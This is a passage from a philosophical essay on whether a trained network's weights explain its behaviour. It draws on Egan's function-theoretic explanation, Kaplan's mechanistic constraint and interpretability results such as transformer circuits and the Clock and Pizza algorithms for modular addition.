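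However, the number of premises depends on how one treats the weights. In Newtonian mechanics, the masses of the planets fill blanks in a pattern and do not count as separate patterns. If the weights also fill blanks, the pattern shrinks to the formula for the architecture, which applies to every network of the same design. This reduces the number of premises but makes the pattern very lax, because large enough networks can approximate any continuous function if their weights can take any values. With suitable weights, one could derive a correct grade, a wrong grade or nonsense.

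The case for counting the derivation as an explanation is stronger once training has fixed the network's weights, because the same 11 million numbers then give a grade for any mammogram. A language model's weights support a much wider range of conclusions. One could compare such cases by counting the bits needed to state the premises instead of the number of premises, which is the idea behind accounts of explanation as compression.

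In *Interpretability and Unification*, Erasmus and Brunet (2022) reply to Prasetya that a derivation from a less unifying set of patterns is still an explanation, although it advances understanding less. They add that unification is a standard for whole theories, not single explanations, and that AI research meets it to some degree. For example, researchers use gradient descent to analyze many different systems, and the design of the mammogram network also works for images of more than a thousand other kinds of things.

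Kitcher excluded the flagpole and hexed salt examples by accepting only derivations that belong to the most unifying set. Deducing heights from shadows requires an extra pattern that adds no new conclusions, so it is not in that set. The answer that less unifying derivations also explain has a serious drawback, because Kitcher's account would then no longer exclude either example.

The answer about theories is more convincing, partly because Prasetya counts conclusions about breast tissue, while Erasmus and colleagues set out to explain what the network does. But the principles that unify AI research concern architectures and training, not a network's particular weights. If those principles provide the unification, someone with only the weights lacks something that helps to explain the output.

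### Explanation without understanding

Erasmus and colleagues argue that understanding requires an explanation and something else that depends on the person, such as the ability to see a theory's consequences without exact calculation, which is de Regt's criterion. A person can therefore have an explanation without understanding it, as may happen to readers of a mathematical proof that relies on a computer for many of its steps, like the proof that four colors are enough for any map. Erasmus and colleagues don't claim that anyone can understand the mammogram network by reading its weights.

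On this view, making a network interpretable means turning an explanation of it into another that someone can understand more easily. One example is a network that has learned the absolute value function. If people care only about positive inputs, they can replace the full explanation with the statement that the output equals the input. A common method for larger networks is to train a decision tree, a branching series of simple tests, to imitate the network. But trees that closely imitate a useful network tend to be very large, so the new explanation may be no easier to understand than the old one.

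Páez calls the claim that opaque networks are explainable "either trivial or false". It is trivial if an explanation is just the set of actual causes, known or unknown, because every output has causes. It is false if an explanation is a true description that someone can always give. His argument that it is false depends largely on the claim that nobody can verify the weights, so it fails for networks whose weights are public.

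Páez's better objection is that people ask for explanations because they want to understand the system, so an explanation that can leave them understanding nothing doesn't give them what they asked for. He would therefore drop the word "explanation" and measure understanding by what people can do, such as predict the system's behavior in a new case, repair it or say what would have happened if things had been different. He would accept simplified models that are not strictly true if they give people these abilities.

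This proposal has the advantage of being testable. Páez describes a 2021 experiment in which van der Waa and colleagues gave people explanations of a system's advice. People who saw which changes would have altered the advice were no better at identifying the deciding factor or predicting new advice than people who saw no explanation. People who saw the system's rules were better at identifying the factor but not at predicting new advice.

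Some of this disagreement is about the word "explain", since both sides agree that a person may have all the weights and understand very little. They could still disagree about why. If the only obstacle is the limits of human readers, someone with enough memory and speed would need nothing but the weights. Prasetya thinks there is also an objective kind of understanding, which consists in deriving many beliefs from few principles and which speed alone would not provide.

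### A network rewritten as tables

Very small transformers make a good test case, because researchers have removed most of the mystery about how they work. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, studied transformers with a single attention layer and no feed-forward layers, and for simplicity they also ignored layer normalization. An attention layer contains several heads, each of which computes its own queries, keys and values and adds its result to the vector independently of the others. This makes it possible to rewrite the whole forward pass as a sum:

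$$\text{scores}=W_UW_E\,t_m+\sum_h\sum_{j\le m}a^h_j\;W_UW^h_{OV}W_E\,t_j$$

The symbols $t_j$, $m$ and $W_U$ mean the same as in the formula for GPT-2, and $W_E$ is the embedding table. $W^h_{OV}$ is the matrix that head $h$ applies to whatever it attends to, and $a^h_j$ is the share of the head's attention that goes to position $j$.

Multiplying the matrices in each term eliminates the internal vectors and leaves only tables about tokens. One table shows how the current token affects the next; for example, "Barack" makes "Obama" more likely. Each head also has an attention table, which shows how strongly the current token attends to each possible earlier token, and an output table, which shows how attending to an earlier token raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. Together, these two tables describe patterns such as "keep … in mind", where "keep" occurs somewhere earlier,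 "in" is the current token and "mind" is the prediction.

Elhage and colleagues found that most heads mainly copy, meaning they make a token more likely to occur again. By one measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a model did this. The researchers consider the measure strong evidence but not proof, because a head can score well on it and still make some tokens less likely to recur.

The tables also explained a kind of mistake. A head that makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in", and "bay" more likely after "keep … at", must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely, because no table in the head relates all three tokens. The attention table relates "keep" only to "in" and "at", and the output table relates "keep" only to "mind" and "bay". Elhage and colleagues often saw such mistakes.

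"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" says that whether deriving a model's output from its weights amounts to full understanding depends on what one means by the phrase. It compares this knowledge to that of someone who looks at a huge database and understands what it means to query it. There is no longer "any algorithmic mystery", it says, but there is far too much in the model for a person to keep in mind. Rewriting the weights as readable tables also makes the description much longer. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries, one for each pair of tokens. A model with 12 heads has 25 tables, and so more than 60 billion entries, about 500 times the number of weights in the smallest GPT-2.

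The entries are also harder to interpret than they look, because a head's attention shares have to add up to one. Suppose a model has to continue "very good so" and "not bad so" with "smile", and "very bad so" and "not good so" with "frown". No sum of separate effects for each word can do this, for the same reason that XOR is not a sum of its inputs, but two heads can. The first head attends to "not" if it is present and then adds nothing. Otherwise it attends to "good" or "bad" and favors "smile" for "good" and "frown" for "bad". The second head treats "very" the way the first treats "not", and makes the opposite predictions when "very" is absent. From the first head's tables, "good" appears to lead to "smile", but this is wrong whenever "not" is present, which one can see only by comparing the entries for "good" with those for "not". Elhage and colleagues note in passing that attention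 depends on all the earlier tokens, but still describe the patterns as something one can simply read off.

For Erasmus and colleagues, the tables are a clear case of interpretation, since they restate one explanation in a form that is easier to understand without changing the outputs. This fits the database comparison well, but it fits the mistake with "keep" less well. One can derive the score of "bay" after "keep … in" from the attention entry for "in" and "keep", the output entry for "keep" and "bay", and the contributions of the other tokens and heads. This doesn't require knowing that the head also handles "keep … at bay", although that is probably why training produced the output entry. A fast enough reader could therefore derive every faulty score from the weights without noticing that the mistakes share a cause. The explanation in terms of the two tables connects these cases, applies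 to any such head, whatever its weights, and suggests letting different heads handle the two phrases as a remedy.

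## Egan's requirement of an independently understood function

Elhage and colleagues explained many separate mistakes in small transformers by relating them to two tables that every attention head has. Egan (2014), in *How to think about mental content*, describes another way to connect a system's outputs, by showing that the system computes a mathematical function people already understand. She calls this function-theoretic explanation and takes her examples from theories of vision, movement and navigation.

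Such an explanation starts from a capacity, such as reaching for a cup. The theorist proposes that the brain exercises this capacity by computing a particular function, in this case vector subtraction. If the hand is 20 centimeters to the right of the chest and 10 in front of it, and the cup is 50 to the right and 30 in front, subtraction gives a movement of 30 to the right and 20 forward. Vector subtraction isn't specific to arms, since a sailor who knows where the ship and a buried treasure lie relative to the home port can use it to set a course. The theorist must then explain what about the normal environment makes computing this function a way to succeed at the task.

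Egan requires an independently understood function only for explanations of this kind. She accepts that revealing a mechanism's causal structure often explains how a particular effect occurs. Her account is therefore compatible with the view that GPT-2's weights explain why it ranked "the" above "Helen" on one occasion. But her account casts doubt on whether the weights alone explain a capacity.

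### Finding an edge

Egan's main example is Marr's theory of how the visual system begins to find edges. Marr proposed that it computes the Laplacian of a Gaussian, a function that first blurs an image and then measures how the slope of the brightness changes:

$$L(x,y)=\nabla^2\,(G_\sigma * I)(x,y),\qquad G_\sigma(x,y)=\frac{1}{2\pi\sigma^2}\,e^{-(x^2+y^2)/2\sigma^2}$$

Here $I(x,y)$ is the light intensity at a point. The Gaussian $G_\sigma$ is a bell-shaped set of weights with width $\sigma$. The star stands for convolution, which replaces each intensity with a weighted average of the intensities around it. The Laplacian, $\nabla^2$, adds the horizontal and vertical second derivatives. From a dark region to a bright one, the rise in blurred intensity steepens and then levels off, so the second derivative changes from positive to negative. Marr and his colleague Ellen Hildreth used these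 changes of sign, called zero-crossings, to detect edges.

A single row of six points is enough to show the procedure. The blur replaces each point's intensity with half of that intensity plus a quarter of each neighbor's. The second difference, which stands in for the second derivative, is the sum of the two neighboring values minus twice the point's own value.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
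|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| After smoothing | 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Second difference | | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 | |

At position 3, for example, smoothing gives 2.5 + 5 + 12.5, which is 20, and the second difference is 10 + 40 − 40, which is 10. (The smoothed values at the two ends are calculated as if the brightness stayed the same beyond the row.) The second difference changes sign between positions 3 and 4, where the brightness jumps from 10 to 50.

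The same second differences can be computed in one step instead of two, by multiplying the five intensities centered on each point by 1/4, 0, −1/2, 0 and 1/4 and adding the results. A network could use these five numbers as weights, and networks trained on images do contain filters roughly like this.

Describing a mechanism this way gives its states what Egan calls mathematical content. The input states stand for the function's arguments and the output states for its values, so one state might stand for the number 50 and another for −10. Mathematical content does not include light or edges. Egan points out that if the same mechanism were in the auditory system, it would smooth a different signal, but its states would still stand for the same numbers. She treats cognitive content, such as "there is an edge here", as an informal gloss on the theory.

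Some philosophers doubt that mathematical content is content at all. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, a review of Egan's 2025 book, observes that Egan seems to claim only that physical states map to a mathematical description. Facchin (2024) argues in *Troubles with mathematical contents* that mathematical contents fail to meet widely accepted requirements. Egan herself writes in her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* that there is little point in asking whether a structure really represents a specific vector, because calling it a representation simply follows from describing the mechanism as computing the function.

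Zero-crossings help an animal to see because of facts about its environment, so the mathematics does not explain why they help. In our world, sharp changes in brightness that show up at several widths of blur usually mark something physical, such as the border of an object, a fold in a surface or the edge of a shadow. If light behaved differently, the same computation might be useless. The role of the environment is more obvious in another of Egan's examples, the psychologist Shimon Ullman's proposal that the visual system recovers the shape of a moving object by computing the only rigid arrangement that fits three views of four points. This works because most objects keep their shape as they move.

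### What the function adds to a list of pairs

If each of the six points can have any of 256 intensities, there are about 280 trillion possible rows. Someone with a list of every row and its output would know the input-output function completely. In Egan's view, recognizing which function this is gives "a measure of understanding" of what might otherwise look like a miscellaneous collection of pairs.

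Understanding the function independently allows us to predict outputs for inputs that nobody has tried. Adding the same amount of light everywhere leaves the output unchanged because the five weights sum to zero. Doubling every intensity doubles the output but does not move the zero-crossing. A steady increase in brightness, such as 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, gives an output of 0 away from the ends, so a steady gradient does not register as an edge there, however bright it becomes.

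Someone who knows the function also knows several ways to compute it. One can blur the image and then take differences, or apply the five weights in a single step. Subtracting a heavily blurred copy of the image from a lightly blurred one gives nearly the same result with the sign reversed. Egan stresses that each algorithm is only a hypothesis about the system and needs its own evidence, but knowing the function gives the theorist hypotheses to start with.

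The function's weaknesses are familiar too. A speck slightly brighter than its surroundings, as in 10, 10, 10, 14, 10, 10, 10, produces second differences of 1, 0, −2, 0 and 1. The sign changes on both sides of the speck, so a system that marked every zero-crossing would mark harmless specks as edges. A designer can therefore expect to need a way to ignore weak crossings.

Egan distinguishes failures in which a mechanism computes its function incorrectly from those in which it computes the function correctly but in the wrong conditions. A drunk person's hand might overshoot a cup, for example, because the motor system miscalculated the difference between two vectors. But when someone in dim light mistakes a shadow for the border of an object, the visual filter may still have computed its usual function correctly.

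Recognizing the function saves little work when the filter has only five weights, because anyone can add them and see that they sum to zero. The same fact could be very hard to notice in a filter spread over thousands of weights and several layers. The value of an independently understood function therefore depends partly on how hard it is to find the system's general properties by other means.

### Kaplan's objection

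Theorists often propose such functions for the brain without knowing how neurons compute them. The philosopher David Kaplan, whom Egan quotes at length, argues that such a proposal explains nothing until it reveals the mechanism. In 2011 he proposed that a model explains a phenomenon only to the extent that its variables correspond to identifiable components, activities or organizational features of the mechanism, and the dependencies among those variables correspond to causal relations among the components. Without this constraint, Kaplan argues, nobody can distinguish models that explain how a phenomenon is produced from those that only describe it or show how it might be produced.

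Egan's counterexample is a theory of how the brain keeps the eyes still. People can hold their gaze for 20 seconds or more in complete darkness, so the brain presumably remembers where the eyes are pointing. The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung modeled this memory as a network of neurons that adds up brief signals about eye movements. If the eyes start at 0 degrees and the signals correspond to movements of 5, −2 and 4 degrees, the stored position goes from 5 to 3 to 7. Mathematically, the network integrates velocity to get position. Every unit connects to every other, and any unit may receive the incoming signals. The model fails Kaplan's test because only the state of the whole network, and no single component, corresponds to the position variable. Egan thinks the model still clearly explains the ability to hold one's gaze.

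Kaplan's wording also allows variables to correspond to activities and organizational features. Egan replies that if a variable can correspond to a state of the whole network, the constraint requires only that the brain realize the function somehow. On an intermediate reading, a pattern of activity across many units could count as a component if researchers can measure it and change it separately from other patterns. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability already treat features this way. Seung's model could satisfy the constraint on this reading, and the example would then show only that the parts of a mechanism need not be single neurons.

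Egan has a better argument where almost nothing is known about the mechanism. Researchers can name brain areas that seem to be involved in recovering shape from motion, but they know little else about how the brain does it. Ullman's function, together with the fact that most objects are rigid, still explains when people see shapes correctly and when they do not. Egan compares this to explaining a forest fire by saying that someone started it on purpose. That explanation leaves out the wind and the chemistry, but it may be what the questioner wanted to know.

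Egan answers the complaint that such models merely describe by contrasting the visual system with the planets. Kepler's laws describe the planets' orbits, but the planets do not compute anything, whereas the visual system is supposed to detect edges by computing a function. This contrast is only as secure as the evidence that the brain computes the function, and Egan agrees that an account of the neural mechanism would make it more secure. She also agrees that a full explanation of a capacity needs both the algorithm and the mechanism.

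Each side is partly right about the two small networks for the absolute value. Knowing that both compute |x| is enough to predict every output of either network in exact arithmetic and to see why 3 and −3 give the same result. But predicting the effect of damage, such as deleting a unit, requires knowing the mechanism, as Kaplan demands.

### A mechanism without an understood function

Egan developed her account for brains, so using it to judge explanations of a language model extends it. In *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute*, she says that function-theoretic descriptions apply to both natural and artificial systems, but her artificial examples are laptops and tablets. Neither her summary of her 2025 book nor Orlandi's chapter-by-chapter review mentions trained artificial networks as something to be explained, though Shagrir says in *On Egan's Conception of Computation* that the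 book allows for the kinds of computational states found in neural networks. Her 2017 paper discusses an artificial network that David Zipser and Richard Andersen trained in the 1980s, but as a model of part of the brain.

In neuroscience, researchers usually understand the function a system computes better than the mechanism that computes it. For example, they have a function for recovering shape from motion but know little about the neurons that compute it. The situation is reversed for a transformer such as GPT-2, where researchers know every weight and operation but have no independently understood function that describes the whole network.

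The formula for a network's forward pass meets Kaplan's standard very well. Each variable in it corresponds to a number that the running program computes, and each dependency corresponds to a step that researchers can interrupt or alter. Kaplan objected that Zipser and Andersen's network was hard to match to neurons in the brain, but that problem does not arise when researchers want to explain the network itself. He considers his constraint both necessary and sufficient for explanation, so he seems committed to the view of Erasmus and colleagues that the weights explain the output. In her 2017 paper, Egan disputes only that the constraint is necessary.

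GPT-2 has mathematical content. Its input-output function is as well defined as the Laplacian of a Gaussian, and every state in the forward pass stands for an argument or a value of some mathematical operation. These operations, including matrix multiplication and the exponential function, are all standard, but there is no theory of what they do in this combination with these weights. A person can understand every part of a network without understanding the whole, as the example of the network built from a logic puzzle showed.

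Mathematicians understand probability theory very well, but it alone cannot explain any capacity that distinguishes the trained GPT-2 from an untrained one. GPT-2's outputs are probabilities, so they are never negative, they add up to one, and multiplying the probabilities of each successive token in a text gives the probability of the text. All of this is equally true of a GPT-2 with random weights, which produces gibberish.

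A more specific proposal is that GPT-2 approximately computes how likely each token is to come next in text from the web. This describes what training rewarded, and it distinguishes the trained network from the random one. However, there is no independent theory of that function either. We can't derive from a theorem whether "Helen" or "the" is more likely after "He held out the letter to" in a given scene. We would have to study a great deal of text or ask people who know English, and their ability to judge this is itself unexplained.

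Egan's account leaves some room for functions that are not standard. She says that the functions in such theories are "typically" well understood, and allows that a theorist may revise a model until no standard function fits it. Her example is Mitchell Marcus's 1980 model of language processing. It began as a type of parser familiar from computer science, and Marcus then added features to match how people handle language, until the only way to describe its function was in terms of the task. Even so, anyone who knows the standard parser understands much of Marcus's. GPT-2 started from random weights rather than from a function that was already understood.

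The lack of an independent function also removes a standard of error. Egan argues that a description of a system's physical states alone never implies that the system made a mistake, but a description of it as computing addition or subtraction can. In a 16-bit format, network B returns infinity for the input 40,000. That is a mistake if B is supposed to compute the absolute value, but it is the correct value of the function that B computes on that machine. Likewise, whatever GPT-2 outputs is the correct value of GPT-2's function, so calling the output "the" a mistake requires a standard from outside the weights.

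Still, a function-theoretic explanation can combine familiar functions computed by parts of a system instead of identifying one for the whole. The theory of reaching that Egan borrows from Reza Shadmehr and Steven Wise divides the task into three computations. The first finds the hand's position from joint angles and other bodily information, the second subtracts that position from the target's position, and the third converts the result into changes in joint angles. If researchers found that parts of a transformer compute functions they already understand, and could show how those parts together produce a capacity, they would have an explanation of the same form, even without a theory of the network's total function.

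### Which function a system computes

Such an explanation requires us to say which function a system or a part of it computes. The philosopher Michael Kirchhoff doubts that any brain literally computes the Laplacian of a Gaussian. In *Author's Reply to Frances Egan*, he points out that the formula assumes noise-free light intensities that vary continuously, and weights that extend infinitely far in all directions. Neurons have none of these properties. He accepts the formula as a useful model but not as a true statement about what neurons compute. Egan replies that the statement is approximately true and that she means it literally. She argues that by Kirchhoff's reasoning, laptops would not compute either, since every physical system is subject to noise.

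For a trained network, people can measure how good the approximation is, an advantage neuroscientists rarely have. Suppose training produces a filter with the weights 0.26, 0.01, −0.49, 0 and 0.23, close to the five weights in the edge example. They add up to 0.01 instead of zero, so in a uniform region of intensity 100 the filter outputs 1 where the ideal one outputs 0. This error is small compared with the outputs of 10 and −10 at the edge, but it could matter a great deal in a scene with only faint edges. Whether the filter "computes" the familiar function then depends on how much error the explanation allows.

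Shagrir raises a different problem, which would remain even if every system were perfectly exact. Consider an electrical gate with two inputs and one output, each of which can have a high or a low voltage:

| First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| high | high | high |
| high | low | high |
| low | high | high |
| low | low | low |

Some two-input logic gates output a low voltage when both inputs are low and a high voltage otherwise. Such a gate computes OR if high voltage stands for "true", and AND if low voltage does. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf argue in *The indeterminacy of computation* that, except in special cases, a system's physical behavior does not determine which function it computes.

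Shagrir imagines the gate in two machines that control an arm with two pressure sensors. In the first, pressure produces a high voltage and a high output moves the arm, so pressing either sensor moves it. In the second, pressure produces a low voltage and a low output moves the arm, so it moves only when both sensors are pressed. The natural explanation of the arms' movements is that the gate computes OR in the first machine and AND in the second. The gate has the same causal organization in both, so the difference must come from something outside it. Shagrir suggests that the function the gate computes depends on whether a given voltage represents pressure or its absence. If so, cognitive content is more than a gloss, because it helps determine the mathematical content.

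In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan answers that the outside facts are causal. One can specify which voltages reach the gate and how it responds to them without mentioning what anything represents, and she holds that these facts fully settle its computational description.

Egan is probably right that the causal facts are enough to explain both arms. But those facts include what the gate is attached to, which is hard to reconcile with her 2014 claim that a mechanism computes the same function whatever its surroundings, including those inside the organism. She could keep that claim by saying the gate's function is just the table of voltages, which is the same in both machines. But then OR and AND, the familiar functions that made the gate's behavior easy to understand, would no longer be part of the description of the gate itself.

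The same ambiguity can arise in a network with exactly known weights. The formula

$$y=1-\operatorname{relu}(1-x_1-x_2)$$

is a shorter version of the one in the puzzle network. For inputs of 0 and 1, it gives 0 when both inputs are 0, and 1 otherwise. It computes OR if 1 stands for "true" and AND if 0 does. The weights do not determine which number stands for "true".

This problem hardly arises for GPT-2's final output, because the vocabulary assigns a token to each score, but nothing similar specifies what its internal units represent. Someone who recognizes a familiar function inside a network has to justify their reading of the units' values, for example by tracing where the values come from and how later parts of the network use them. Méloux and colleagues found many labelings for the tiny XOR networks, which suggests that a good match between a familiar function and a few units is weak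 evidence by itself.

### What "well understood" means

The phrase "well understood" seems to make explanation depend on what mathematics is known at the time. Egan's list of standard functions includes the fast Fourier transform, a quick method for splitting a signal into waves of different frequencies. Suppose someone in 1700 had a network that did this to sounds. No one could have recognized the function, since Joseph Fourier did not publish his work on such sums of waves until the early nineteenth century. By Egan's criterion, a function-theoretic explanation of the network would have become available a century later, although nothing about the network had changed.

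Egan can accept this consequence. She says that explanation is typically relative to people's interests, and that assigning mathematical content has a practical rationale, because theorists choose from a "toolbox" of functions they already understand. The toolbox grows, so people may become able to explain something with a function they couldn't use before. This doesn't change which functions the system computes once its states have been matched with numbers.

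If the toolbox can grow, perhaps people could add GPT-2's own function to it by studying it. Naming the function would not be enough, because "GPT-2 computes *g*" is uninformative if all people know about *g* is that GPT-2 computes it. This is presumably why Egan wants the function to be understood independently of its use in the theory. But people can come to understand a function independently of the problem that first made it interesting. In the 1820s, the astronomer Friedrich Bessel studied a family of functions while working on the motion of planets. Engineers now use Bessel functions to describe vibrating drumheads and radio signals, and a student can learn their properties without hearing about planets.

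Something similar could happen to *g* if mathematicians proved general facts about it, or if the same function turned up in other systems. Katz and colleagues took a small step of the first kind when they proved that an aircraft network always advises "clear of conflict" at large enough distances, a result that covers infinitely many inputs. Enough such results would amount to real knowledge of a network's function, so there is no sharp line between functions that people understand and those they do not.

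A theory of *g* itself is unlikely, though, because even simple facts about much smaller networks can be extremely hard to prove. One more step of training would also replace *g* with a slightly different function, so a theory that applied only to *g* would be out of date. A theory of what the functions that networks learn from text have in common would be much more valuable, because it would still apply after further training and would cover more than one model.

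Prior understanding of a function may be part of what explains a system's behavior, or it may only help people grasp the explanation. Egan ties explanation to understanding, since she says that the explanatory benefit of these descriptions depends on the functions already being well understood. The edge filter suggests that the two are separate. It does not respond to uniform light because its weights add up to zero, and this would be true even if nobody had ever noticed it. Familiarity with the function lets people give the explanation, but it neither causes the output nor entails anything about it. This supports the distinction that Erasmus and colleagues draw between explaining and understanding.

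The list of weights may still not be as good as the familiar function. The Laplacian of a Gaussian has general properties that each account for a very large number of outputs, and it had them before anyone discovered them. A lookup table of 201 random numbers almost certainly has no such properties, so a mathematician could study it for years and still have only the 201 rows. Whether GPT-2's function is more like the Laplacian of a Gaussian or the table depends on the function itself, not on how much mathematics people know.

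## Recognizable functions found inside trained networks

Nobody knows whether GPT-2's function has general properties like those of the Laplacian of a Gaussian. In several other networks, researchers have found functions that mathematicians already knew. These cases differ in how much of the network's behavior the known function covers and whether it also explains the network's mistakes. One concern is that researchers may find only the functions they already know.

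### A transformer that adds with cosines

Modular addition starts again from 0 at a fixed number, so 10 + 3 is 1 on a 12-hour clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers to add modulo 113, where 100 + 50 is 37. Their main network has one attention layer with four heads, one feed-forward layer with 512 units, and more than 200,000 weights. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of those pairs right but still failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100 percent, a delayed success that researchers call grokking.

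The researchers chose the function of the whole network, so they knew it from the start, but they did not know how the network computed it. One of them, Tom Lieberum, noticed that the network's internal values rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased. Neel Nanda then worked out an algorithm from the weights.

The algorithm places each number *n* on a circle at the angle *wn*, where *w* is 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number called the frequency. At frequency 1, the numbers go around the circle once in order. At frequency 14, each step from one number to the next covers 14/113 of a turn, or about 45 degrees. Adding two numbers means adding their angles. Totals above 112 need no special treatment, because 113 steps always make a whole number of turns.

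The network stores cosines and sines rather than angles, but the addition formulas from school trigonometry give the cosine and sine of the sum:

$$\cos w(a+b)=\cos wa\,\cos wb-\sin wa\,\sin wb$$

$$\sin w(a+b)=\sin wa\,\cos wb+\cos wa\,\sin wb$$

Applying the first formula again, to *a* + *b* and −*c*, gives a score for each candidate answer *c*:

$$\cos w(a+b-c)=\cos w(a+b)\,\cos wc+\sin w(a+b)\,\sin wc$$

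The score is 1 if *c* is the right answer and lower for every other candidate. This last step is easy for a network because cos *wc* and sin *wc* are fixed numbers that can serve as weights. The earlier step is harder because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Nanda and colleagues found that the attention and feed-forward layers perform this multiplication together.

For 100 + 50 at frequency 14, the cosine and sine are −0.768 and 0.640 for 100, and 0.341 and 0.940 for 50. The formulas give −0.864 and −0.504 for the sum. The candidate 37 has the same cosine and sine, so its score is 0.864² + 0.504², which is 1. The candidate 38 scores only 0.712, but 45 scores 0.998, because eight steps of 14/113 fall just short of a full turn. One frequency therefore leaves near-ties. The network breaks them by adding up the scores at five frequencies:

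| Candidate | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.00 |
| 38 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 53 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

No wrong candidate has a higher total than 53, which ties with 21. (The table counts the five frequencies equally, while the trained network gives some of them more weight than others.)

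Five cosines, with one coefficient each, account for 95 percent of the variance in the network's roughly 1.4 million scores for all pairs and candidates. A good fit could be a coincidence, so Nanda and colleagues also tested it by altering the network. They found that 433 of the 512 feed-forward units closely followed simple formulas in sines and cosines of a single frequency. When they replaced these units' outputs with the formulas, accuracy stayed the same and the loss, the error that training reduces, rose by only 3 percent. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably. Deleting the ten directions in the feed-forward layer's output that carry the cosines and sines raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from random guessing.

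They also removed everything from the scores except the five frequencies, and the loss fell by 70 percent. What the algorithm leaves out therefore seems to be mostly residue that makes the network slightly worse, so the algorithm adds better than the network does. The algorithm can still explain the network's capacity to add, but finding the exact score the network gives to 45 on one occasion requires the residue, and therefore the weights.

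The finished network makes hardly any mistakes, but the algorithm helps explain the ones it made earlier in training. During the first 1,400 passes, the network memorized its training pairs. The cosine mechanism grew over the next 8,000 passes, while accuracy on new pairs stayed low. Researchers needed to know the algorithm to measure this progress. Accuracy jumped only after weight decay, which shrinks weights during training, had begun to remove the memorized answers.

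### Clocks, pizzas and remainders

A network can use the same circles in another way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59. They call the algorithm described above the Clock. In one network, they fixed the attention so that it did not depend on the input, which prevents the attention layer from multiplying terms that depend on *a* by terms that depend on *b*. The network still learned to add, and they proposed that it uses an algorithm they call the Pizza.

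The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between two numbers on a circle. On a 12-hour dial, the midpoint of 1 and 5 lies in the direction of 3, and that of 7 and 11 in the direction of 9. Both pairs add up to 6 on the dial, and both midpoints lie on the line that runs from 3 to 9 through the center. Every possible sum has its own such line, so the network only has to determine which line the midpoint is on. Both ends of a line count as the same answer, so this step needs an absolute value instead of a multiplication. Two ReLU units can compute an absolute value, as they do in network A.

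The method breaks down when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the center of the dial, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The scores that the two algorithms give to a candidate *c* show the same weakness:

$$\text{Clock: }\cos w(a+b-c)\qquad\qquad \text{Pizza: }\left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c)$$

The extra factor shrinks toward zero as *a* and *b* approach opposite sides of the circle.

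To test this, Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the network with fixed attention. The Pizza formula accounted for 99 percent of the variance in the network's scores, and the Clock formula for 75 percent. The network's accuracy dropped to 33 percent overall, and to zero at particular differences between *a* and *b*, as the Pizza predicts. With three circles, its accuracy was 91 percent. A network with ordinary attention was fully accurate with three circles, and with fewer circles its accuracy did not depend on the difference. Both intact networks add perfectly, so the function they share does not predict these errors.

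Many networks fit neither description. Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained arranged the numbers in clean circles, as did between 6 and 12 percent of those with two to four layers. The standard for a clean circle was strict, but some of the other networks arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves that nobody had analyzed. The fact that a network computes a familiar function is therefore weak evidence that it uses a known algorithm.

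McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the variants share a single, more abstract algorithm, a loose version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By that theorem, the remainders on division by 7 and by 13 identify any number from 0 to 90. For example, 10 is the only number in that range that leaves 3 on division by 7 and 10 on division by 13. One can therefore add modulo 91 by adding the two kinds of remainder separately.

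The theorem doesn't help with 113, which is prime. But a cosine also narrows down the answer, though less sharply. In the worked sum, frequency 14 gives almost equal scores to 29, 37 and 45, while frequency 35 strongly favors 37 over the other two. McCracken and colleagues propose that each frequency selects a set of candidates in this way and that only the right answer belongs to all the sets. They replaced the first-layer units of many networks with plain waves, usually without losing accuracy.

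The researchers say they first expected to find the Chinese remainder theorem itself, then loosened the idea when networks used frequencies that did not divide the modulus. They may have found what they were looking for, since many procedures combine partial clues until one answer is left. But their version also predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows with the logarithm of the modulus, which could have proved false. The networks they trained on a wide range of moduli fit that curve closely. However, an algorithm abstract enough to cover both the Clock and the Pizza cannot predict which sums a damaged network will get wrong, because the two differ in those errors.

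Some of the same researchers now doubt that the two algorithms are distinct. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, looked at the values entering the feed-forward units in hundreds of networks. With both ordinary and fixed attention, these values formed the flat disc of midpoints typical of the Pizza. They found the same disc in a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. However, their finding is about an early stage of the computation. Zhong and colleagues measured the final scores of the two networks and found that they differed sharply in how much they depended on the difference between *a* and *b*.

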